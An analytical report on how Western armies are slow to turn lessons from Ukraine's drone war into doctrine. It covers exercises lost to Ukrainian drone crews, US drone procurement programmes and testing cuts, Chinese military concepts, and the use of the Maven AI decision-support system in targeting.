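Estonia had run a similar test a year earlier. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drone Operators Defeated NATO Combat Group During Joint Exercises*, which also relies on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes Hedgehog 2025 as an exercise of more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries. In one scenario, a force of several thousand, including parts of a British brigade and an Estonian division, attempted a mechanised attack. One participant recalled that the force moved without camouflage, pitched its tents and parked its vehicles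 in the open.

Aivar Hanniotti of the Estonian Defence League, a volunteer force, led about 100 Estonians and Ukrainians on the opposing side. He said they destroyed two battalions in a day and that the NATO units "didn't even get to our drone operators". Watson, by contrast, says his company put pressure on the drone operators at Hohenfels.

RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drone operators completely wrecked NATO drill scenario, Politico reports* (2026) describes the same pattern in Sweden.

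| Exercise | Ukrainian drone crews | Their opponents | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedgehog, Estonia, May 2025 | One team of about 10 | Several thousand British, Estonian and other troops | 17 armoured vehicles destroyed and 30 other strikes in about half a day |
| Exercise in Sweden, spring 2026 | 17 | About two dozen tanks | Part of the scenario restarted three times |
| Combined Resolve, Germany, April–May 2026 | Number not disclosed | About 3,500 US troops | Brigade counted as destroyed, vehicles returned to play |

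### What a lost exercise can measure

*Drone Warfare And Officer Training*, an article on what NATO officers should learn from Ukraine, argues that exercises cannot predict the outcome of a war because controlled conditions cannot reproduce one, but that repeated failures can expose a weakness in how a force is organised or trained. That seems right here, since the attackers had trouble in all three countries that hosted these exercises, and one badly led brigade is unlikely to explain that.

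The most reliable finding is how quickly the drones found their targets, because a camera that can see a tank in an exercise can usually see it in war. The number of vehicles destroyed is much less reliable, because a drone that hovers over a tank in an exercise has not had to get through jamming in the last few metres, strike a weak spot and explode. In Ukraine a great many attack drones fail to hit anyone.

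The small training area at Hohenfels also favoured the drones. It measures 14 by 27 kilometres, while drones in Ukraine can make movement dangerous up to about 25 kilometres from the front, so an American brigade there had almost nowhere to gather out of reach. Lieutenant Colonel Arbo Probal, who heads the Estonian forces' unmanned systems programme, said the aim at Hedgehog was to create stress and "cognitive overload" as quickly as possible. An exercise designed to overwhelm a force will often do so, which makes Hedgehog useful for training but less useful as a forecast.

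It is also hard to tell how much of each defeat was due to the Ukrainians, because resident opposing forces know their ground and are meant to be difficult to beat. Militarnyi cites a source who said that during NATO's Joint Viking exercise in Norway in 2025, organisers asked Finnish reservists playing the enemy to go easier on American troops. A better test would be for the same brigade to face the Hohenfels battalion twice, once with the Ukrainians and once without.

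The visiting Ukrainian regiment is also an imperfect substitute for the Russian army. Nemesis is an elite unit, and its crews are probably more skilled than those of most Russian units, but the Russian army would bring artillery, missiles and far more drones.

None of this evidence measures external lag in years. Although Ukrainian crews had four years of war behind them, Watson's soldiers needed only hours to learn to hide better. But Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Ukrainian units have tacit knowledge, gained by doing, that training in the United States cannot replicate. Some of the gap may therefore close in days, while some may take years.

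### "We will fight differently"

Andreasen's main complaint is that senior leaders afterwards avoided changing by saying that American forces will "fight differently" from Ukraine's, a phrase he has often heard from them. Retired Lieutenant General Curtis Buzzard has similarly argued that the United States and its allies are learning too slowly. He wants them to turn observations from the war into changes in doctrine, organisation, training and equipment, test the changes, and repeat the process.

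There is a serious argument for the leaders' view. An article that Andreasen criticises attributes much of the drones' success in Ukraine to poor manoeuvre and weak air power, especially on the Russian side. It recommends that armies study and use drones but predicts that drones will remain "dangerous but limited" against troops who use combined arms well. Horowitz replies that the lesson does not depend on a Ukrainian-style ground war, because drones and sensors were also central to the fighting among the United States, Iran and Israel in 2026.

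Combined Resolve settles only part of this disagreement. It tested whether an American armoured brigade could manoeuvre under drones, and at first the brigade mostly could not. It was a much weaker test of air power, since a brigade in a real war would expect aircraft and long-range missiles to hit drone crews, depots and headquarters far behind the front. But nobody knows how well such strikes would work against thousands of small, scattered crews, so relying on them is risky. An exercise that gave the attackers realistic air support and let the Ukrainians fight without limits would be more informative.

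### What the US Army has written

The Army had already changed its main operations manual when the brigade went to Hohenfels. The March 2025 edition of Field Manual 3-0 told commanders to protect against constant observation and to "make contact with sensors, unmanned systems, or the smallest element possible", the U.S. Army reported. Under the second instruction, a drone or a small patrol should meet the enemy before the main force does. The new edition also included short case studies from the war in Ukraine.

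Soldiers have followed these instructions unevenly. Thirteen months after the Army published them, drones found the brigade's vehicles within minutes. In a later exercise at the same training centre, Saber Junction, about half of the 173rd Airborne Brigade's engagements began with drone contact, according to ABC News' *Ukrainians embed with US forces during drills to teach the latest* (2026). The 173rd is lighter than an armoured brigade and easier to hide. It also had more help in following the instructions, which were much the same for both brigades. The training unit in Germany had 1,900 drones, about a dozen Ukrainians were advising the Americans, and some of the 173rd's soldiers had been to Ukraine at the start of the year.

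The counter-drone manual, ATP 3-01.81, gives more practical guidance. According to Soldier Systems, it is mainly for commanders and staff at brigade level and below, junior leaders, platoons and squads, and trainers will also use it in their courses. The May 2025 edition came out roughly three months before the brigade deployed, and it covers passive defence, including hiding. Yet Watson describes his company changing how it concealed and spread out its vehicles only after it met the Ukrainians. The manual alone had not changed how they operated, perhaps because the soldiers had not absorbed it or because they needed to hear drones overhead before they took it seriously.

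There was less written guidance on drone attack. Ten days before Combined Resolve began, the Army had still not published ATP 3-90.51, its techniques manual on small drones, which it wanted to base on soldiers' experience.

Small Wars Journal's *Drone Dominance in Contact* (2025), a field report from the 2nd Brigade of the 10th Mountain Division, contains the sort of experience the writers need. Over a year of training, the brigade's drone operators worked out several methods:

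- Scouts checked an objective by drone in as little as 30 minutes, when doing it on foot would have taken hours.
- Platoons launched their drones away from the place where the platoon was waiting, normally 200 to 400 metres from the objective.
- Operators used FPV drones for attack and hardly ever for reconnaissance, because those drones are noisy, have short battery life and carry poor cameras.
- A crew dropped pine cones in place of bombs and "destroyed" armoured vehicles from more than 700 feet up.
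- Another crew flew FPV drones up and down a road during an attack to make the defenders stop and take cover.

The report gives less reason to think the rest of the Army could do the same. Three qualified instructors had to train more than 150 operators. Practice flights at the brigade's base needed five weeks' notice until the division relaxed the rules in October 2025. A shortage of spare parts grounded nearly 85 percent of one type of reconnaissance drone, so the scouts could not watch some of the areas they were responsible for. A good techniques manual could spread the pine-cone drill to other brigades, but they would still need instructors, airspace and spare parts.

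*How The Army Fights*, the October 2026 guide, is by contrast about large operations and strategy, though Peck quotes the line "it will affect how tactical units execute warfighting at echelon", meaning at each level of command. Soldier Systems Daily lists its four elements as convergence, strike, close battle and endurance. General LaNeve, who wrote the guide, had used the same four in August in a short statement of the Army's direction, so the guide expands on a view he already held.

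Officers have taken up the guide quickly. Soldier Systems Daily reports that the 5th Security Force Assistance Brigade, an advisory unit, went to a Pacific exercise partly to see how its work fitted the four elements. The guide can give staffs a common vocabulary within months, but a squad leader with a new attack drone will learn much less from it than from the 10th Mountain Division's report.

### The end of the experimental battalion

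In 2025 the U.S. Army assigned an airborne infantry battalion in Europe to learn from Ukraine and speed up the use of drones. According to *How Ukraine's Drone War Is Forcing the U.S. Army to Rewrite* (2025), such units are meant to use drones to find and kill the enemy before the infantry makes contact. Less than a year later, the Army's top general ordered the battalion back to traditional infantry work (ABC News, *Army will shut down a unit in Europe*, 2026). *US Army to end experimental drone battalion in Europe* (Sampson, 2026) dates the change to the end of the Saber Junction exercise.

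People who fear that the Army is retreating from drones can point to several events around the same time. CBS News' *U.S. Army moves to end drone battalion set up to absorb lessons* reported tension between LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, and the officers who had envisioned the battalion. LaNeve had taken over in April after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed General Randy George, who had championed drones. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll, another supporter, resigned at the end of the summer. In *The Army Azimuth*, LaNeve (2026) announced an emphasis on "the fundamentals of Soldiering".

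These changes worry Horowitz, but he does not think they prove a retreat. LaNeve was undoing many of his predecessor's decisions, and the administration was moving the Army's attention away from Europe, so the battalion might have been cut even if nobody had doubted the value of drones. The Pentagon's own drone programme did not depend on Driscoll. *The Army Azimuth* promises to pair soldiers' judgement with autonomy and AI, and a soldier who cannot hide or patrol well will not survive long under drones.

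The strongest reason for concern is that Army leaders agreed on the need for drones but had not yet decided how to structure ground forces around them, as an Army official told the Associated Press. Units were receiving attack drones down to company level, the official said, but the Army needed to do more than add drones to an infantry battalion. A battalion organised around drones was a direct way to test a different structure. Closing it did little harm if it had already produced a clear answer. Otherwise, the Army will have to work out the structure with less evidence, and the writers of its manuals will have to wait or guess.

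Dougherty (2026), in *Achieving Breakthrough*, thinks the Army is asking too narrow a question. American leaders plan to use masses of drones to clear a path for tanks and other armoured vehicles. Dougherty compares this with the First World War, when generals used ever heavier shelling to clear a way for the infantry and made the deadlock worse. He wants new units of robotic craft that fly just above the ground and manoeuvre as vehicles do. The comparison is a useful warning, but by 1918 better artillery methods, combined with tanks and new infantry tactics, did help armies to advance. A battalion-sized trial would be a cheap way to find out whether massed drones would help armoured vehicles advance or worsen a deadlock.

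### Allied doctrine and officer training

Among the allies in these exercises, Estonia has the best claim to have changed. It brought in the Ukrainians, according to Sten Reimann, a former head of Estonian military intelligence who helped to arrange it, and its partners had to face weaknesses they might otherwise have ignored. Its forces have a programme for unmanned systems, and by January 2026 its 1st Infantry Brigade was fitting anti-drone cages to its armoured personnel carriers. The cages suggest that the army is acting on the lesson, but they do not prove that every company now fights differently, and Estonian troops were among those who lost at Hedgehog.

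Sweden's army looks further behind. A year after Hedgehog, when NATO's armies already knew its result, 17 Ukrainians stopped a Swedish armoured force three times in an exercise. This suggests that the lesson had not yet reached the tank crews, though one exercise is little evidence about Swedish manuals, and an army that invites such an opponent clearly wants to learn. Hedgehog had shown other countries the problem, but each army apparently still had to lose an exercise itself before its units changed.

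*Drone Warfare And Officer Training* finds that NATO and EU forces have begun to collect and standardise lessons from Ukraine but have not yet fully added them to doctrine and officers' courses. Russia has been quicker to build its lessons into education. It has opened a separate military school for officers of its drone troops, and other officer schools teach defence against FPV attacks. It has also bought 18,000 drones for 450 ordinary schools and plans to include drone building and piloting in more than 4,500 by 2030. These figures show the government's intentions more than the quality of the teaching, but the training will matter if the officers and recruits of the 2030s arrive already able to fly drones.

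In its doctrine, NATO already tells commanders to practise "mission command", in which a senior commander sets the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. The article argues that senior officers should also give up part of the work of interpreting the battlefield, because a Ukrainian squad leader can now watch several square miles and may direct strikes 10 to 15 kilometres away. The unit with the best drone picture would decide what that picture meant.

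Andreasen credits the Ukrainians' success at Hohenfels mainly to how they combined constant reconnaissance, specialised crews, direct communication between units and a shared picture in Delta. The shared picture seems to conflict with the article's claim that Ukrainian forces do not consistently build the complete high-level picture NATO would expect. Both can be true if everyone can see the shared picture and nobody at the top has to approve each use of it. Russia's success with centrally run drone units is harder to reconcile with the article, because it suggests that tight control can also work, at least for a few well-staffed units.

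### What Chinese writers propose

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Its writers use the term "intelligentised warfare" for fighting in which weapons, command and planning all use AI, and they expect it to follow the mechanised and networked warfare of earlier decades.

Within that debate, Wang Ronghui set out the idea of "dissipative warfare" in two articles in the PLA's official newspaper, in May 2023 and September 2025. Ruzic describes it as an attempt to increase entropy, a physics term Wang uses for disorder, in an opponent's military, political and economic systems. The attacker repeatedly senses what is happening, decides, acts and evaluates the result, aiming to cause disorder faster than the opponent can clear it up. In a hypothetical case, a headquarters is still checking a suspicious radar contact when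 the power fails and a wave of false reports arrives, and each unresolved problem makes the next one harder to handle.

Ruzic reads the articles as a plan to exploit Western caution. Western armies take time to have people review targets, certify software and audit decisions. These checks protect American troops from their own machines, but on Ruzic's reading, Wang sees the delay they cause as a weakness to attack.

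The PLA can learn without a war by studying other countries' fighting, as everyone else did after Nagorno-Karabakh, and through its own exercises. At Zhurihe in Inner Mongolia, visiting brigades fight a resident opposing force, much as American brigades do at Hohenfels. Ruzic adds that the PLA's exercises increasingly include rapid prototyping and experiments, and that official links between civilian firms and the armed forces bring commercial AI into military use. In March 2026 unmanned boats practised coordinated patrols and interceptions off the southern city of Zhuhai. In the exercise Joint Sword-2024B, ships, aircraft, coast guard vessels and rocket forces rehearsed a blockade of Taiwan's ports.

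These exercises test coordination better than fighting ability. A rehearsed blockade gives crews practice at working together, but they don't face an experienced opponent who is trying to make them fail. The PLA may run harder exercises in private, and its internal assessments could be as blunt as Watson's or Hanniotti's.

Foreign readers can easily make too much of Chinese military publications. Two newspaper articles by one writer are closer to a concept than to doctrine, even in an official paper. An analyst in Beijing would make the same mistake by reading Dougherty and concluding that the US Army was about to replace its tanks with hovering robots. Official newspapers may also print ideas to impress rivals, please superiors or win an argument inside the service.

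Ruzic concedes that this account of China rests on outside indicators because the institutions are opaque. Ruzic is less careful elsewhere in the article, crediting China with "unlimited defense budgets", which no country has. Ruzic also argues for reforming American procurement, and that case is stronger if China is a formidable rival.

Combined Resolve shows what official accounts can leave out. Preston's article, which the US Army released in early May, quotes the brigade's commander praising a "world-class" opposing force but does not mention the Ukrainians. In August, the public learned from a newspaper that the brigade had been defeated. If a Chinese brigade lost as badly at Zhurihe, foreign analysts would probably have only an official account like Preston's.

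## Buying drones before deciding how to use them

When a US brigade lost to Ukrainian drone crews at Hohenfels in the spring of 2026, the Army had no techniques manual on small drones, but the Pentagon already planned to buy about 340,000 of them. Internal lag starts when units first use new equipment, so speeding up deliveries alone makes it longer.

### From requirement to spare parts

A conventional purchase has seven steps:

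1. Requirement: officers describe a task, who will do it and what the equipment must be able to do.
2. Test: engineers check the equipment, then ordinary troops try it in realistic conditions.
3. Contract: the government chooses a maker and orders a quantity.
4. Delivery: units receive the equipment.
5. Unit organisation: commanders decide which units hold it and who operates it.
6. Training: operators, their leaders and the units around them learn to use it.
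7. Sustainment: the force pays for repairs, spare parts, software updates and replacements.

Doctrine normally plays a part in procurement from the start. Armed forces base the requirement on a rough idea of how troops will use the equipment, and troops try out that idea in tests. Doctrine writers can then draft a manual during production, so that units can train from it when the equipment arrives. This method can keep internal lag short, but Ruzic puts the usual time from concept to deployment at five to ten years, during which external lag may grow.

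If drones arrive before the doctrine is written, each battalion has to settle the fifth and sixth steps for itself. Supply also suffers, because nobody can order the right number of spare parts without knowing how often crews will fly. The 10th Mountain Division's reconnaissance drones were grounded as a result. A purchase can shorten the lag, though, if the contract pays for instructors and for drones that trainees may crash.

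### Replicator

The Pentagon announced Replicator in August 2023 and promised thousands of uncrewed systems within two years. Officials wanted "attritable" systems, cheap enough for commanders to accept losing some, to offset China's greater numbers of ships and missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the Pentagon asked to move $300 million to the effort in fiscal 2023, obtained $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025. The Pentagon chose systems including the Switchblade 600 loitering munition and an uncrewed submarine.

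In June 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth testified that Replicator had made "enormous strides" (Responsible Statecraft, *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*). By the August deadline, troops had received hundreds of systems. T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase, said thousands more were on contract (DefenseScoop, *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*, 2025).

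Congress knew little about how troops would use the systems, and some members had trouble obtaining even the concepts of operation that describe this. In January 2026, five months after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service still listed basic questions for lawmakers to pursue, including how many people it would take to operate thousands of systems, what training they would need, and whether the services would have to reorganise. It also asked whether the systems had enough range for the Pacific and could cope with its weather.

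The Pentagon may have answered these questions in secret. The DOD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) examined whether the first systems met the needs of the US command in the Pacific, but it is classified and has no redacted version.

Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) attributes Replicator's troubles partly to its lack of a permanent home and steady funding. The lack of a home probably hurt doctrine too, because a programme outside the services has no school of its own to write a manual and teach it. The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

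### Drone Dominance

In July 2025 Hegseth signed a memorandum, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, that let colonels and navy captains buy and test small drones without waiting for a central programme. The services were to treat these drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft, and to give every squad attack drones by the end of fiscal 2026.

The Drone Dominance Program followed. In December 2025 the Army announced that $1 billion would pay for about 340,000 small drones over two years (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). That is less than $3,000 each. The Pentagon chooses suppliers through competitions called Gauntlets. Eleven companies made the leaderboard of the first, which ended in March 2026. Harper (2026) reported in September, in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, that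 the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the top performers after the second.

*Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) describes delivery delays in the first round. The Pentagon named its preferred warheads only in June, three months after that round's competition (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones*). Crews can learn to fly without a warhead, but nobody can write a drill for carrying and arming one without knowing which warhead it will be.

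Even so, by late September the Army had roughly met Hegseth's deadline for the equipment, though operator training had fallen behind. That autumn the Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* of the "slow and incomplete application of lessons" from recent wars to training and doctrine. The complaint covers the whole military, but squad drones are a clear example.

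Doctrine has probably kept up with purchases better in defence against drones. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reproduces a Pentagon announcement that US forces in the Middle East had received more than 25,000 systems that year for about $782 million. More than 24,000 were counter-drone systems. The Army had issued a new edition of its counter-drone manual in May 2025, before those deliveries began. The other systems included about 1,300 one-way attack drones, for which there was no comparable manual at the start of 2026.

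### A $54.6 billion request

DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For 2027 the administration asked for up to $54.6 billion, an increase that DefenseScoop (2026) put at more than 24,000 percent. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called the group a "pathfinder" that looks for the best technology and works on integrating it, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request also covered training and sustainment, so on paper the Pentagon meant to pay for more than hardware. Oliverio gives this division of all but $1 billion of it:

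| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 | 32% |
| Counter-drone systems | 14.4 | 27% |
| Logistics under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| Autonomous systems that work together | 4.5 | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 | 8% |

Congress was unlikely to approve most of this. The administration had put only $1 billion in the ordinary budget and sought the other $53.6 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Senate appropriators were already sceptical of another such bill for defence in June, according to *‘A terrible risk’: Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill* (Novelly, 2026). Hegseth was still asking for roughly $50 billion through reconciliation in October. This was probably much the same money as the $53.6 billion, although Oliverio treats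 the two as separate.

In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released its own draft, *Defense, 2027*. The bill, which was not yet law, sets aside $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG, and spreads the money across the services. If the $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the ordinary budget, DAWG would receive about 7 percent of what the administration wanted and nearly 18 times what it had the year before.

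The committee objected to paying for lasting needs with one-time money, and noted that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reports the same objection to the missile defence plan. The objection applies especially well to drones, because a single payment can buy a large stock of them, but instructors, ranges and replacement drones need money every year.

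In Alabama, members of the 20th Special Forces Group told Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who directs DAWG, that they were using six to eight systems in an exercise and wanted to settle on one or two, because each required different skills. Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026) reports that Marks seemed particularly worried about losing money for common standards, controls and training. Cutting that work would lengthen internal lag even if troops received just as many drones, because doctrine writers would need a separate drill for almost every model.

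### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence policy bill had already included a robot warfare command under a four-star officer, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026).

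A memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained, set these dates:

- 4 December 2026: instruct the services on career fields for robotics.
- 31 December 2026: consult Congress on the command's powers, including its power to buy equipment.
- 7 January 2027: nominate a commander.
- 1 October 2027: begin operating.

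None of these milestones concerns doctrine, although career fields affect it by determining whether skilled operators stay long enough to teach others. The command could also help with doctrine if it receives the "service-like authorities" Hegseth wants. US Special Operations Command has such powers, which by law let it buy its own equipment and develop its own doctrine. Congress would have to grant the new command similar powers. Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote in the memo that, without legislation, Hegseth could delegate the powers he already has.

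A single command might reduce confusion over who is responsible for the Navy's robotic systems. Navy officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that confusion and inefficiency persisted because nobody had formally assigned those responsibilities. GAO's *Navy’s Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), based on a classified report from March 2025, adds that the Navy has since reorganised in ways that may help. Williams's *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster* (2026) reports that lawmakers were still pressing the Navy for a clear strategy on drone boats in June.

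The plan also adds offices. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component of the command. Scanlon (2026) reported in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* that an Army memo on 1 October also ordered a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. The Army's manual writers will probably have more people to consult. If the command keeps its own drone units, it may also have the kind of friction with corps commanders that Ukraine's separate drone branch has.

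*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) finds that both chambers of Congress worry that the Pentagon has not used the flexible buying powers it received in recent years, so new powers may not be the main thing it lacks. The Senate's version of the defence policy bill would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

### Fewer independent testers

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee tests in which ordinary troops use a weapon roughly as they would in battle. The office reports to Congress and the defence secretary, not to the people buying the weapon. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The Pentagon called much of the office's work redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a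 year.

Realistic testing affects doctrine because it is often the first time anyone outside a programme watches troops use the equipment and records what goes wrong. Steckler warns that "gutting" the Pentagon's ability to test could discourage adoption, because troops will not rely on systems they do not trust.

The Gauntlets replace some of what long tests provide. In the qualifiers for the second Gauntlet, 49 companies entered 79 systems and each company brought 20 drones, according to Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026). The total was 980 drones, or about 12 per system. Twelve flights are enough to weed out a bad design, and a $3,000 drone's software could easily be out of date before a longer test ended.

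Twelve attacks are far too few to find a rare fault. Suppose guidance software steers a drone towards the wrong vehicle once in every 100 attacks. The chance that the fault never appears in 12 attacks is 0.99^12, or about 89 percent. Testers would need about 300 attacks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. A competition is therefore a reasonable way to buy drones that a person steers all the way, but a poor way to buy weapons that choose their own targets. The Pentagon can still run longer tests on those weapons, but it now has fewer independent people to oversee the tests.

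### Britain's drones go to crews who know how to use them

Britain bought drones faster than it changed its own army. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness, said that British drone deliveries to Ukraine had grown from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025, and called for procurement to take two years instead of six. Ruzic cites these figures as a sign that Western governments recognise the problem.

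The drones went to an army that already had pilots, workshops and working methods, so it had most of what it needed to use them. The British Army lacked this advantage, and in the same year that deliveries grew tenfold, part of a British brigade took heavy simulated losses to Ukrainian drone crews in Estonia.

Britain may still gain from the gifts, because its manufacturers learn how their drones perform in battle. But buying drones over two years does not mean troops will change how they fight in that time.

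### Ruzic's case for buying from the battlefield

Ruzic compares three ways of acquiring military AI. Western governments prioritise compliance, so they certify, document and test a system before troops use it. Russia fields a weapon early and improves it using combat reports. China, in Ruzic's view, tries to combine Western technical depth with Russian speed. Ruzic argues that the United States risks losing future wars because its adversaries adapt faster, even if its own algorithms are better.

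Ruzic's comparison of speed is weaker than it looks because it sets Western programmes of five to ten years, which take a weapon from idea to deployment, against adversaries' "adaptation cycles" of six to 18 months, which only change existing weapons. Ruzic's main case, Russia's Lancet loitering munition, was in development before 2022. A fair test would compare how long each side takes to modify a weapon in service, and Ruzic reports that German contractors now send software updates directly to the front.

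Ruzic also wants programme managers to report cost per effect, or total cost divided by confirmed results. In the article's example, a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, and a $30,000 loitering munition that destroys one costs $30,000. The tenfold advantage assumes that the small weapon never misses:

Cost per target = price ÷ share of munitions that destroy a target.

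At Russia's claimed hit rate of 77.7 percent, the cost per target rises to about $38,600, even if every hit destroys its target. At 10 percent it reaches $300,000, the same as the Reaper's. The calculation also leaves out the reconnaissance drone that finds the munition's targets, the Reaper's weapons and the months the Reaper spends on surveillance. The small weapon may well be cheaper per target, but the example cannot show by how much. A comparison with an American loitering munition such as the Switchblade would be more informative about procurement, because the two weapons do the same job.

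Other parts of the evidence weaken the argument. Ruzic presents Replicator as proof that the Pentagon can field systems within 24 months, but the programme had delivered only hundreds of systems by its deadline. Ruzic also writes that Russian forces integrate lessons into doctrine while Western ones debate requirements, but gives no example of a Russian manual or course. Russia has struggled to spread the skills of its Rubikon drone centre, which suggests that a force can engineer quickly without developing shared doctrine.

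A narrower claim still stands, that combat exposes faults laboratories miss and that makers who hear about them quickly can fix them quickly. The Bumblebee drone is a good example, since Ukrainians improved this Western-funded weapon in battle, outside normal procurement. Ruzic's proposals are also more cautious than the headline argument. Development would take at most 12 months, but a system would have to prove itself in battle before mass production, and ethics boards would rule within 72 hours. Ruzic would place Pentagon representatives with allied forces to send lessons to programme managers, and they could send the same lessons to doctrine writers at almost no extra cost.

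### Letting units work it out

Creed's point that doctrine writers need units' experience to work from is a better defence of buying early than Ruzic's. Allen told MeriTalk about an Army brigade commander who visited in May 2025. The brigade had no modern drones when he took command, but after using Replicator systems in operations he counted them among his most lethal assets. The brigade also gave Allen's team a "laundry list" of things to fix. Allen had run the programme, so he had reason to tell a success story, but the list is the kind of knowledge that a requirement written without that experience would have missed.

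The special forces soldiers in Alabama also knew which systems they wanted to keep because they had flown all of them. Early buying is worthwhile when someone collects such judgements and acts on them. Otherwise the Army pays repeatedly for different units to discover much the same things.

The number of units involved matters as much as the length of the lag. Suppose an army gives drones to one battalion for 24 months, settles the doctrine, and then issues drones and training together to 100 battalions. Its troops have spent 24 battalion-months using drones without settled doctrine. If it instead issues drones to all 100 battalions at once and settles the doctrine in 12 months, the internal lag is half as long, but the total is 1,200 battalion-months. Issuing them all at once gets drones to most troops two years sooner, which could be worth the extra exposure if war is close. In peacetime,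 a small early purchase gives doctrine writers much of the same experience at far less risk.

The US Army assigned an airborne battalion to drones in Europe for this purpose. *Lawmakers with 'deep concerns' press Army leadership* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent in Congress signed a letter protesting the Army's decision to end that mission.

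## AI decision support in use ahead of its rules

AI decision support can spread through a military faster than drones because it needs little new equipment. By March 2026 the US military was using the Maven Smart System in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). It was also using Maven in the war with Iran, which the United States and Israel had begun bombing on 28 February.

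On 9 March, nine days into the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote a memo to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it steady funding. Bloomberg (2026) reported that Feinberg also expected the change to bring rigorous testing standards and clear accountability.

### Following a target through Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 to help analysts who had more drone video than they could watch. Google withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data company, took over. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes today's system as a collection of parts that generate targets, match them with weapons and assess the damage. The chatbot Claude, made by Anthropic, was added later. It helps the other parts work together and makes them easier to operate, but it does not directly recommend targets.

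The article also cites Shashank Joshi of The Economist on how the US plans targets. In his account, a commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no-strike" lists of places such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write orders from it. Maven speeds up some of these stages.

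Several sets of rules apply to targeting. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page instruction on identifying and approving targets. The services also have targeting doctrine. The subjects listed in the U.S. Air Force's *3-60 Summary of Key Changes* include planned targets, targets that appear during an operation, and limits under the law of war.

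| Step | Person's task before | Person's task with Maven | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in | Gather images, intercepts and reports from separate systems | Check that the combined picture is current | Joint target standards |
| Detection | Search images for possible targets | Confirm or reject what software has marked | Joint target standards |
| Ranking | Order targets by the commander's priorities | Accept or change the software's order | Targeting doctrine |
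| Human review | Verify each target and check the no-strike list | The same, for many more targets | Joint target standards, law of war |
| Approval | Decide, with a lawyer's advice | The same, often with less time per target | Rules of engagement, law of war |
| Strike | Carry out the attack | Largely the same | Rules of engagement, weapons policy |
| Assessment | Compare images from before and after | Check the software's estimate | Targeting doctrine |

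The person's task changes most in detection and ranking, where it shifts from finding things to checking them. An analyst searching an area for a warehouse has to look at the surrounding streets and may notice a playground next door. If the picture arrives with a box already drawn around the warehouse, the analyst can check it without looking anywhere else.

The written rules for review and approval change least, but the people who apply them have a much heavier workload. The joint standards still require them to verify a target. More detailed guidance has to cover how they check a software recommendation.

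### Why the weapons directive does not settle the matter

The Pentagon's best-known rules on military autonomy are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The latest version known to be public, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms that people operate remotely. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* quotes its central test, which is whether a system, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

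A tool that only recommends targets does not meet that test. If an officer approves each target, a person has intervened, even if software found, ranked and described the target and the officer looked at it for ten seconds. The bomb used may be an ordinary guided one. The directive can therefore apply to a drone that steers itself for its last 300 metres but not to software whose recommendation led an officer to send a bomber across a country.

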